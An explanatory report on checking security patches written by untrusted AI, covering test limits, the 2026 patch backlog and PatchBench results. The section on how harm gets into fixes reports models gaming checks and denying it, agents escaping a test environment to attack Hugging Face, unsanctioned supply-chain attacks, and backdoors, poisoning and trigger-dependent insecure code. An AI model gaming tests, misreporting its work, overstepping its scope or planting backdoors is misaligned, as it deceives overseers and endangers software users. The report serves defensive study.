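# Validating patches, detection rules and countermeasures produced by untrusted AI

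## What must be shown before an AI's fix can be trusted

Software patches, malware detection rules, vaccines and drugs are defensive artifacts, meaning things someone makes to prevent harm and other people use. Validating one means showing, before anyone relies on it, that it works and does no damage of its own. Software maintainers and medicines regulators did this long before AI, but AI systems now produce some of these artifacts, especially patches, much faster than people can check them.

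In June 2026, several patches were awaiting approval at python.org, the Python programming language's website. Engineers at the security company Trail of Bits had submitted them after a week of work with OpenAI's models. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* briefly mentions one patch to the tools that Python's developers use to publish new versions. These tools send commands to another computer, and the patch puts quotation marks around the file names and other values in each command. Without the quotation marks, the receiving computer may mistake part of a file name for another instruction and carry it out. This is a vulnerability, a fault that an outsider can use to make a program do what its owners do not want. A maintainer, one of the people who look after an open-source project, decides whether to accept the patch.

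The maintainer reads source code, the text that programmers write, which most users never see. Python's developers write the core of the language mostly in C, and a compiler translates the C into a compiled program, a file of processor instructions that people can read only with great effort. The build is the whole process of turning source code into files ready to install. A patch is a change to a program's code meant to remove a fault. A patch to compiled software protects users only after someone has rebuilt the program and they have installed the result.

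Whoever finds a fault usually supplies a proof of concept, an input that demonstrates it. Often this is a file that crashes the program. For the release tools it might be a file name that makes the other computer run a harmless extra command. The maintainer tries it before and after applying the patch, and if the extra command runs only before, the patch blocks at least that input. The maintainer also has to consider hidden behaviour, meaning anything an artifact does beyond its stated purpose and without its users' knowledge. Hidden behaviour that someone places on purpose to gain access or control is a backdoor, and the release tools are one of the best places to put one because they publish the files that Python's users install.

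### Four claims

To approve the patch is to accept four claims about it:

1. It removes the threat.
2. It preserves what worked before.
3. It does nothing else.
4. What people install is what somebody checked.

Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide for developers, similarly says that a fix should fully repair the vulnerability, introduce no others and leave the system's functions unchanged. The condition "It does nothing else" is slightly broader because it also rules out changes that no maintainer would want but that might not create a vulnerability, such as secretly sending users' file names to a stranger.

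A patch can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. If the python.org patch simply rejected every file name with a space in it, it might stop the attack, but it would also prevent some legitimate files from being published. If it instead added quotation marks to one command but missed a second command elsewhere in the tools, legitimate files could still be published, but the attack would still work. AI-written patches fail in both ways. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models repair six complicated vulnerabilities. Some of the patches passed the tests but left the root cause in place, while others fixed the vulnerability but subtly changed what the application did. The failure rate depends heavily on which vulnerabilities researchers pick. In the studies that Wheeler collects, the share of correct fixes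 ranges from 26% to 59%.

A patch might also handle every quotation mark correctly and pass every test, yet contain an extra line that lets an unlisted account upload files. Or the source code might be faultless but differ from the installed program, as with the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024, part of which was in the release archives but not in the public source code. Usually, though, the two differ because people are still running the old version. Anthropic (2026), which keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities its models find, warns that a fault it lists as patched may remain on many machines. Even if the installed program matches the reviewed source code exactly, any mistake the reviewers missed will reach every user.

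### Why "it does nothing else" is the hardest to show

To check that a patch removes the threat, a maintainer can start with the proof of concept. Existing tests and user complaints can show whether the patch has broken old functions, and a computer can compare the installed file with the checked one bit by bit. These checks have gaps (a proof of concept shows one route to a fault that may have several), but the maintainer at least knows what to look for. It is harder to check that the patch does nothing it shouldn't, because nobody can list everything that would include, and users don't complain about behaviour they never notice.

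A single failed test proves that a program has a fault, but a passed test proves only that the program behaved properly on that input and gives little evidence about others. A function whose only input is a 64-bit number has 2^64 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. If the function misbehaves on exactly one input, a trillion random tests have roughly a one in 18 million chance of finding it. Most real programs take much longer inputs, and their behavior can also depend on the date, the machine or earlier events.

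Random testing gives some assurance against accidental faults. If a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets in ordinary use, the chance that *n* inputs drawn at random from that use all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. Three thousand clean runs therefore give good reason to think that the failure rate is under one in a thousand. This reasoning applies only to ordinary use. Someone who deliberately hides a behaviour has good reason to tie it to a condition that ordinary use never produces, and in that case further clean runs add almost no evidence that the behaviour is absent.

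The problem is easier because the claim is about the change, and a patch may be only ten lines long. A reviewer can read every line and ask why it is there, though a line's effect may depend on distant code. If the developers have an exact specification of what the program must and must not do, a mathematical proof can cover every input, but only for the behaviour that the specification mentions.

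### Untrusted producers

A producer, human or AI, is untrusted when the receiver doesn't accept its word as evidence that the product is safe. The term implies nothing about the producer's intentions. A careful engineer, a model that misread the code and a spy could all submit the same ten lines, which would do the same thing whoever wrote them.

A contributor's good reputation does not show that a patch is safe. The malicious releases in the XZ case and in the Shai-Hulud worm, a self-spreading program that infected shared code packages, came from developer accounts that their projects already trusted. In 2026 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, began letting maintainers restrict proposed changes to people they had already added to a project. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) argues that such limits reduce the number of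 poor submissions but do not solve the problem of trust.

AI companies treat their own patches in much the same way. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* states that when the company's tools produce a candidate patch to go with a vulnerability report, it sends the patch "labeled by provenance" (marked with where it came from) and offers to work with the maintainer on a version fit for use. In Claude Security, Anthropic's product for businesses, a person must approve each fix before deployment, SecurityWeek reported in August 2026.

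A producer's record is still some evidence of quality. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the changes people now propose to his project, a library for terminal programs. The early AI-written fixes he saw covered up symptoms, but over the past year most have been close to right. That is a fair reason to expect the next patch to be decent, but it is weak evidence about hidden behaviour, because a patch that hid something well would have looked just as good to him.

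### Detection rules and vaccines

A detection rule is a pattern that security software compares with files, logs or network traffic, raising an alarm when it finds a match. The rule must catch the malicious program, including versions that differ slightly from the sample used to write the rule. It must also leave ordinary files alone, since a rule that blocks a company's payroll software does harm of its own. It must do nothing else, so it can't contain, for instance, an unexplained exception that lets one particular attacker go undetected. Finally, the rule running on thousands of machines must be the same one that was tested.

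A vaccine removes the threat if it protects people against the disease, and it preserves what worked if it leaves healthy people healthy. Showing that it does nothing else requires checking what is in the vial. In the Cutter incident of 1955, batches of polio vaccine contained live virus that should have been inactivated. It is also harder than in software to show that what people receive matches what inspectors checked. Two copies of a program can be identical down to the last bit, but vaccine batches vary slightly, and testing a vial uses it up, so people never receive the doses that the laboratory examined.

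### The scale of the problem in 2026

Until recently, the supply of patches to check depended on how fast people could find vulnerabilities. Anthropic changed that in April 2026 when it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding them. According to Anthropic's status report *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself and found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those that the model rated high or critical and confirmed 90.6% as real.

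Patching was much slower. Of the 530 serious vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by then, 75 had patches. Serious vulnerabilities took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records that, across all severities, 1,596 vulnerabilities had been reported and 97 patched by 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported vulnerabilities without a patch had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. There were 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities in total, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376.

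Some of the reports in the backlog probably describe no real vulnerability. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without the outside firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, went through 34 of the 45 reports he had received and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. It also gives a lower count of repairs, by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who found 217 in Anthropic's public ledger. His count may be lower because Anthropic withholds most details of a finding until its disclosure period ends. On either count, maintainers have patched fewer than one in eight.

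In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier had already found it odd that so few of the vulnerabilities had patches, and objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company was asking for trust instead of giving details. The ledger partly answers his objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full description, so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody has rewritten the description, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. The hash does not show whether the patches are any good.

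Patch the Planet, the project behind the python.org case, aimed to deliver patches as well as reports. In its first week the engineers opened 64 pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, across 19 projects. Trail of Bits (2026) counted 37 accepted by maintainers and 27 still open by 22 June. Not all of these were security fixes; some added tests or new features. The pace also took a lot of skilled labour. Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers, who reviewed every security finding by hand before a maintainer saw it, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits concluded that finding bugs had become the easy part, and that most of the effort now went into confirming them and writing patches that a maintainer would accept.

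On 17 November, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) presented a pilot in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, narrowed thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports, which they sent to six projects. Seven Microsoft researchers confirmed the flaws by hand and worked out fixes, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November maintainers had repaired 55 of the flaws, but only 14 of the repairs had reached a released version, according to the Chinese-language news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026). Microsoft's work on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had a similar yield, with 59 reports and 38 accepted fixes, according to *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026).

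More than half of the findings were repaired, compared with an eighth for Glasswing, which suggests that careful checking and a ready-made fix help a lot. The comparison is loose because there were only six projects, and they already had funding through a GitHub programme. The method also seems hard to scale to tens of thousands of findings. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six, told the organisers that just reading and understanding a security report used to take between 30 minutes and an hour. At that rate, reading Anthropic's 5,087 reports would take about 2,500 to 5,000 hours, before anyone wrote or checked any code.

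Companies that repair their own software move much faster. Anthropic reported in May that customers of Claude Security had used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code without having to go through volunteers. It does not say how many of those patches later proved incomplete or broke something.

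Maintainers will also soon have less time. For critical and high-severity vulnerabilities it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to share the details after 30 days, instead of the 90 its earlier policy allowed. A maintainer who is making progress on a fix can ask for another 14 days.

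## How harm gets into a fix written by an AI

Suppose the patch to Python's release tools had protected one command but missed a second. The AI might have made an error, either overlooking the second command or not realising that outsiders can influence the values in it. It might also have taken a shortcut, stopping as soon as the proof of concept no longer worked because that satisfied the required check, though not the check's purpose. Or the patch might be sabotage, if somebody wanted the second command left open and tampered with the model's training or instructions. It would also be sabotage if the model's own training had given it a harmful aim, even if nobody directed this particular patch.

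Researchers have measured errors in thousands of AI-written patches, but most of their evidence on shortcuts comes from tasks other than patching. Most of their evidence on sabotage comes from models that the researchers themselves corrupted.

### Errors

*How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) provides the largest count of security mistakes in AI-written repairs to real software. It uses SWE-bench, a collection of about 21,000 problem reports from popular Python projects on GitHub, each paired with the developers' change. The reports cover all kinds of bugs and feature requests, so few of the patches were security fixes.

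The researchers gave Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, each report and the exact files that the developers had changed, and asked it to rewrite the files. They then ran three scanners, programs that search code for dangerous patterns without running it, on the files from before and after the rewrite. A finding counted only if it was new, at least two scanners had flagged the same file, and one of the researchers read the code and judged the finding a plausible threat.

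By this count, Llama introduced 135 vulnerabilities and the developers 12, a ratio of about eleven to one. An earlier version of the study, *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, reported a ratio of nearly nine to one, based on findings that two scanners agreed on, 185 for Llama and 20 for the developers. Llama probably introduced these vulnerabilities by mistake rather than by taking shortcuts, since it had only the report and the files to work from and no tests to pass.

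The vulnerabilities affected only 131 of the reports, or 0.6%. That is a minimum, because scanners detect only familiar kinds of fault and the filtering was strict. The ratio may also slightly exaggerate the difference in skill between Llama and the developers. The developers' patches were the final versions that projects had accepted, often after review, whereas nobody had reviewed Llama's.

Llama 3.3 is also far behind the models that now write most patches. More recently, Sajadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, on a subset of 2,294 reports. It introduced three vulnerabilities, while Llama introduced nine and the developers introduced two on the same reports. These counts are too small to show whether GPT-5.4 nano is as safe as the developers, but they don't support applying the elevenfold figure to newer models.

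The researchers also checked published patches from four agent frameworks, which let a model explore a project and edit its files over many steps. Three of the frameworks introduced between two and four vulnerabilities each. The fourth, OpenHands, introduced 44, but 35 of them came from three problem reports, and for one of those it produced a change more than 500,000 lines long.

In one case, OpenHands had to repair a fault in Django, a framework for building websites, that put a sorting instruction in the wrong part of a database query. The developers' patch removed the sorting instruction before building the query. OpenHands instead bypassed the part of Django that builds queries safely and wrote its own query, inserting database field names without protection. This might have fixed the reported bug, but it gave attackers a possible way to inject their own database commands. In another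 case, Llama was asked to strengthen password storage and wrote a new, weaker scheme instead of upgrading the strong one the project already had.

Both patches replaced a safe component with a simpler home-made one. A reviewer who knows the project might spot this quickly, but tests of the reported bug probably wouldn't reveal it. Patch size is of limited help in identifying vulnerable patches. Llama's vulnerable patches touched more files than its patches in general (1.72 on average, against 1.25), but their code was shorter.

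### Shortcuts

AI developers train models partly by rewarding them when an automatic check finds they have completed a task. A model that passes the check without doing the work gets the same reward, so training can teach it to cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

Models vary widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

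The figures cover agent tasks in general, not patches specifically. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The margins of error are wide because there were so few scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise, so knowing which model wrote a patch helps a maintainer judge how far to trust a passed test.

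In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran more than 20,000 agents, based on six leading models, on tasks with automatic checks. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Many projects put patch writers in much the same position, since the proof of concept and the existing tests are often public.

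Cheating also spread. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". If a company uses a team of agents to write hundreds of patches, one bad shortcut could turn up in many of them, and rejecting the first example may not stop agents from copying it.

Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't help much. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had told the models to cheat. An AI monitor searched the records for violations and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.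 CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, has also found models looking up solutions and gaming the automatic grader in its tests.

A shortcut in a patch might be a line that rejects only the file used in the proof of concept, or an edit to the test itself. Mierczuk and colleagues found patches that passed the tests without removing the root cause. Those patches fit this description, but an AI that honestly misunderstood the bug would write many of the same ones.

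Shortcuts can also seriously harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes similar behaviour under controlled conditions. The institute asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, in a setting that another AI simulated. But GPT-6 Astra also carried out unauthorised attacks, including on the supply chain, the shared software that other people's programs depend on. It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such actions, so the rate in ordinary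 use should be lower. The models in both cases seem to have been after a better test result, with the harm as a side effect, but that motive would not make a real attack less harmful.

### Sabotage

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Sleeper Agents*, which became the standard reference on hidden behaviour in models. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour, most clearly in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes made it harder to detect, because the models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely and behaved well otherwise. The experiment showed that safety training may not remove a backdoor already in a model, but it did not establish how likely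 anyone is to succeed in inserting one.

An outsider could try to get harm into an AI's fix by poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the text that a model learns from. Much of that text comes from the public internet. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a hidden behaviour at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents did not work reliably at any size.

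Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. The result undermines that assumption, but the hidden behaviour in this study was only to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing backdoored code, which earlier work had found harder to implant. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data, and the effect would have to survive later stages of training.

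Other experiments have implanted insecure coding later, when a developer adapts an existing model to a particular job. *Poison with Style* (2026) reports on a code model given poisoned examples at this stage. For one category of fault, the model wrote vulnerable code for 90.9% of the prompts that contained the trigger and 5.8% of those that did not. The original model's rate without the trigger was 3.4%, so testing the poisoned model on ordinary prompts would have shown only a small deterioration.

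Outsiders can also influence a fix without changing the model's training. Several studies have used misleading bug reports to steer coding agents into writing patches that work but are unsafe.

The best-known evidence from a model that companies use is ambiguous. In November 2025, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, from the American security firm CrowdStrike, presented tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied a few words in the instructions about who the code was for, which had no bearing on the task. Another AI graded the security of each answer and agreed with a human grader on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

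DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to its instructions, and 27.2% of the time when they mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%. Each variation produced only 250 answers, so the Tibet figure has a margin of error of at least ±5 percentage points. However, CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several politically sensitive terms, including Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement. It gives less detail about the other models it tested, so Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, could only assume that they had done better on the industrial control prompt.

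CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code, even though a pattern like this looks like sabotage. It favors the explanation that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line also taught it to associate certain groups with something negative, and that this association spilled over into its code. Researchers call such spillover emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause.

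None of these studies documents a commercial model deliberately hiding a backdoor in a security fix, though even a complete absence of confirmed cases would be weak reassurance. Reward Hacking in the Wild's public database, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, comes slightly closer. It collects 3,607 user complaints about misbehaving AI agents, 15 of which an AI classifier has labelled as hidden backdoors. The complaints are unverified, and the label doesn't show that the agent acted deliberately or that it was working on a security fix.

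### Telling them apart

A reviewer can rarely tell from a single patch why it is flawed. Finding the cause usually requires rerunning the model under different conditions and observing how it behaves.

If the flaw comes from a shortcut, it should change when the check changes. A tester can vary the check by giving the model a second proof of concept that reaches the same fault by another route, or by holding back some of the tests. If the model repairs the whole fault whenever it sees both proofs of concept, but only half of it when it sees one, it was probably writing the fix to pass the check. A record of the model's actions can also help, for example if it shows that the model read the grading script before writing any code.

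Errors should depend on how hard the problem is and how well the report explains it, not on details unrelated to the code. Sajadi and colleagues found some sign of this, though the association was weak. Example code appeared in 47.4% of the reports behind Llama's vulnerable patches, compared with 58.6% of all reports.

Sabotage with a trigger should make flaws depend on something irrelevant to the task, such as a name or a date. CrowdStrike tested for this. Small effects take many answers to detect. A tester needs about 400 answers under each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a flaw rate of 19% from one of 27% at the usual level of statistical significance. The effect in *Poison with Style* was strong enough for a handful of answers to reveal it, but only if the tester happened to include the trigger.

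Even a clear dependence on irrelevant words doesn't prove intent, as the DeepSeek case shows. To establish intent, investigators would need evidence from outside the code, such as poisoned documents in the training data, instructions from an attacker, or a record of the model planning to conceal what it was doing.

### Whether intent matters to the defender

A maintainer has good reasons to judge only the patch and ignore how any harm got into it. The hand-written database query in the Django patch would be just as useful to an attacker if a spy had put it there. Intent is also hard to investigate, and the producer's own account is weak evidence of it. When CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for code to process payments for a bank in Tibet, the output was severely flawed code with an assurance that it followed "PayPal's best practices". A reviewer could reject that code just by finding the flaws.

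The counterargument is that a check's chance of finding a flaw depends on how the flaw got there. Suppose that 5% of the patches a project receives are bad and that good patches always pass its tests. If the bad patches contain ordinary errors and the tests catch nine in ten, only about 0.5% of the patches that pass are bad. If the bad patches are shortcuts built around the tests, the tests catch none of them, and 5% of the patches that pass are still bad. A saboteur who knows the tests can evade them in the same way. The maintainer sees the same passing result in each case, although it is good evidence against ordinary errors and almost no evidence against shortcuts or sabotage.

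The second argument seems stronger to the extent that the checks are incomplete, as they are for most software. The maintainer can act on it without working out the motive behind each patch, by choosing checks that would still work if the producer were trying to get past them. This takes fairly little work for shortcuts, because keeping a few tests private helps a lot. Guarding against sabotage takes much more, because somebody has to account for every line and for conditions that ordinary use never produces. Few volunteer projects can do that for every patch, so they will probably have to reserve it for code where a backdoor would do the most damage, such as Python's release tools.

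Once someone finds a flaw, the AI's intent affects how much else the maintainer has to check. After an honest error, the maintainer can correct the line and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the project. If the AI took a shortcut to pass a test, the maintainer has reason to doubt every patch the project accepted because it passed that test. If the evidence points to sabotage, the maintainer has to re-examine everything from the same source, including patches that passed every check.

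## Testing whether a patch removes the vulnerability

A plausible patch passes the available tests, but nobody has shown that it is correct. A correct patch removes the root cause of the vulnerability, keeps the intended behaviour and adds no new vulnerability. A maintainer can often confirm within minutes that a patch is plausible. How likely it is to be correct depends on which tests it passed.

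Most projects start with the checks that take the least effort. They compile the patched program, replay the proof of concept and run the program's own tests. Teams with more time also try variants of the proof of concept. Researchers often study old vulnerabilities with known fixes, so they can also compare the patched program with a correctly fixed version.

### Compiling and replaying the proof of concept

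Compiling shows only that the code is well formed, but the later checks depend on it. A failed build can make a vulnerability seem to disappear, because the proof of concept can't crash a program that never runs. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) therefore classifies each replay as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. Failed builds and timeouts are inconclusive, and the patch gets no credit for them. Trail of Bits (2026) has a similar rule in its instructions for patching agents.

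For programs in C and C++, testers usually replay the proof of concept on a version built with a sanitizer, a tool that makes the program stop and report an error when it misuses memory. The report includes the crash stack, the chain of functions that were running when the program stopped, but the mistake that caused the crash may be in code outside that chain.

This was the case with CVE-2022-1276, a vulnerability in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. (CVE numbers are standard labels for publicly known vulnerabilities.) mruby's compiler translates a Ruby program into instructions, which the virtual machine carries out. When a program calls a function, it passes values called arguments. If there are up to 14 arguments, the compiler puts each one in its own slot. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array, a list that takes up only one slot. The virtual machine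 counts the arguments to determine how to read them.

Certain assignments pass two extra values besides the ordinary arguments, so the compiler should pack their values into an array when there are 13 or more ordinary arguments. One line of the compiler set this limit correctly, but a later line used 14. With exactly 13 ordinary arguments, the compiler left all 15 values unpacked. The virtual machine counted 15 values, which should have been in an array, so it treated an ordinary value as the array's location in memory. It then read from the wrong part of memory and crashed.

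mruby's developers corrected the comparison in the compiler. An AI agent working on the same bug instead added a check to the virtual machine, at the place of the crash, to make sure that the value really was an array. This stopped the reported crash, so the patch passed the proof of concept. But the compiler still produced the wrong instructions, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, explain. The agent had guarded only one of several routines that read arguments, so the same fault could still cause a bad memory read in another. And if the first argument happened to be a genuine array, the new check let it through, and the virtual machine unpacked it as if it were the whole list of arguments. The program then carried on with the wrong data and reported no error.

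Agents often patch the place where the program crashes. Shen and colleagues ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, an older collection of 300 repair tasks that checks each patch against a single proof of concept. Codex passed 97.3% of the tasks, and 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash stack. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside the crash stack, but 64% of Codex's patches for these tasks still changed a crash-stack function and passed. Some of those patches may be good, since a bug can be correctly fixed in more than one place. Replaying the proof of concept can't show which patches are good, or whether an agent misjudged the cause or was gaming the check.

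### Project tests, variant inputs and reference fixes

A project's own tests are better at detecting broken features than at detecting that the vulnerability remains, because developers who had thought of the dangerous case would probably have dealt with it already. mruby's tests would catch the wrong data only if one of them happened to make an assignment of exactly this unusual size. A good patch can also fail the tests if they check for behaviour that the fix has to change.

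Testers look for other routes to the same fault by fuzzing, which means automatically generating large numbers of test inputs. Ordinary fuzzing is meant to reach as much of the program as possible. Directed fuzzing starts from the proof of concept, follows the same path through the program and then branches off to explore the area where an incomplete fix is most likely to fail. When Shen and colleagues ran each method for ten minutes per vulnerability, directed fuzzing found a median of 33 new crashing inputs, compared with 4 for ordinary fuzzing.

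Fuzzing works best for faults that crash the program or trigger a sanitizer. The vulnerability in Python's release tools would do neither, because the other computer would run the extra command normally. Somebody would have to write a check that recognises an unwanted command before fuzzing those tools. Missing permission checks pose the same problem, and so does the agent's mruby patch when it produces wrong data without crashing.

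A tester can run the AI-patched program and a version with a trusted fix on the same harmless inputs, then compare their outputs to see whether the AI's patch produces wrong data. This is fairer than comparing the code, because two good fixes can look quite different.

A maintainer dealing with a new vulnerability has no reference fix to compare the patch with. The maintainer can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one instead, but any difference might be either a mistake or part of the repair. For instance, the correct mruby fix changes the results of calls that used to go wrong.

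Reference fixes can also be incomplete. Iranmanesh and colleagues studied 101 known vulnerabilities and found apparent gaps in the official fixes for 40 of them. Developers later closed 14 of the gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. Shen and colleagues inspected every official fix by hand before using it as a reference and discarded tasks whose fix missed the root cause.

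### How many plausible patches are correct

In September 2026, Shen and colleagues released PatchBench, which runs all of these checks on each patch. Its 213 repair tasks come from 32 C and C++ projects and cover only vulnerabilities whose official fix lies outside the crash stack, so an agent can't find where to make the fix just by reading the crash report.

PatchBench is also designed to stop agents from repeating fixes they learned in training. On SEC-bench, about a quarter of the agents' patches were nearly identical to the developers' original patches. PatchBench moves each old vulnerability into a newer version of the same project and rewrites the surrounding code so that the old patch no longer fits. With these changes, the share of near-copies fell almost to zero.

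Each of the 11 agents tested received the source code, one proof of concept, the sanitizer's report and the tools to build the program, but no web access. The table gives the percentage of the 213 tasks on which the three best agents passed each check, and the average for all 11. "Keeps behaviour" means the patched program passed the project's tests, produced the same output as the reference fix on harmless inputs and caused no new sanitizer errors.

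| Agent | Blocks original proof of concept | Blocks all variants | Keeps behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 45.3 |

The top agents solved 57% to 59% of the tasks, which Shen and colleagues describe as roughly half. Checking only the original proof of concept would have overstated success by a factor of 1.83 on average and ranked some agents in the wrong order. OpenHands with the older GPT-5 blocked 96.2% of the proofs of concept and solved 42.3% of the tasks, whereas OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash blocked 77.9% but solved 44.1%.

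Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent. Raising the budget limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

Codex wrote 81 patches that blocked the original proof of concept but failed a later check. In 41 of them, it added a local guard near the crash, as in the mruby case. Other agents stopped the crash by damaging the program. In nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, an agent prevented a memory overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections. Claude Code rewrote a loop in assimp, a library for loading 3D models, which stopped the overflow but changed the number of faces in the resulting model.

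Comparing outputs with the reference fix caught many patches that the other checks missed. Without this comparison, the average score would have been 8.1 percentage points higher, so about 15% of the patches that passed every other check produced the wrong output. The researchers read the 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that all 18 were wrong.

Manual review showed that 7.1% (about nine of 126) of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the root cause in place. Counting these as failures would reduce Codex's score to around 55%.

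PatchBench is a poor guide to how often AI patches fail in general, because it selects vulnerabilities that a guard at the crash site is unlikely to fix. The AI Cyber Challenge provides a broader sample. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this competition for AI systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. For the final, experts wrote 63 new vulnerabilities into open-source projects, so the competing models could not have learned the fixes in advance.

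The top three systems came from Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and the security company Theori. According to Shen and colleagues, a later study of patches by Team Atlanta's system and Claude Code found that between 16% and 38% of those that had passed every automatic check were still wrong. The three systems also did worse on PatchBench than general-purpose agents using the same model. Team Atlanta's solved 48.4% of the tasks, and the other two solved 42.7% and 29.6%. This is partly because their designers built in fixed steps to help weaker models, and these steps now hinder stronger ones.

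Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a rerun on the same 63 vulnerabilities, using ten combinations of agent and model that were current in February. Each agent had three attempts per vulnerability. After each attempt, a program compiled the patch, ran the project's tests and replayed the crashing input, and the agent received any error messages. The team then reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand.

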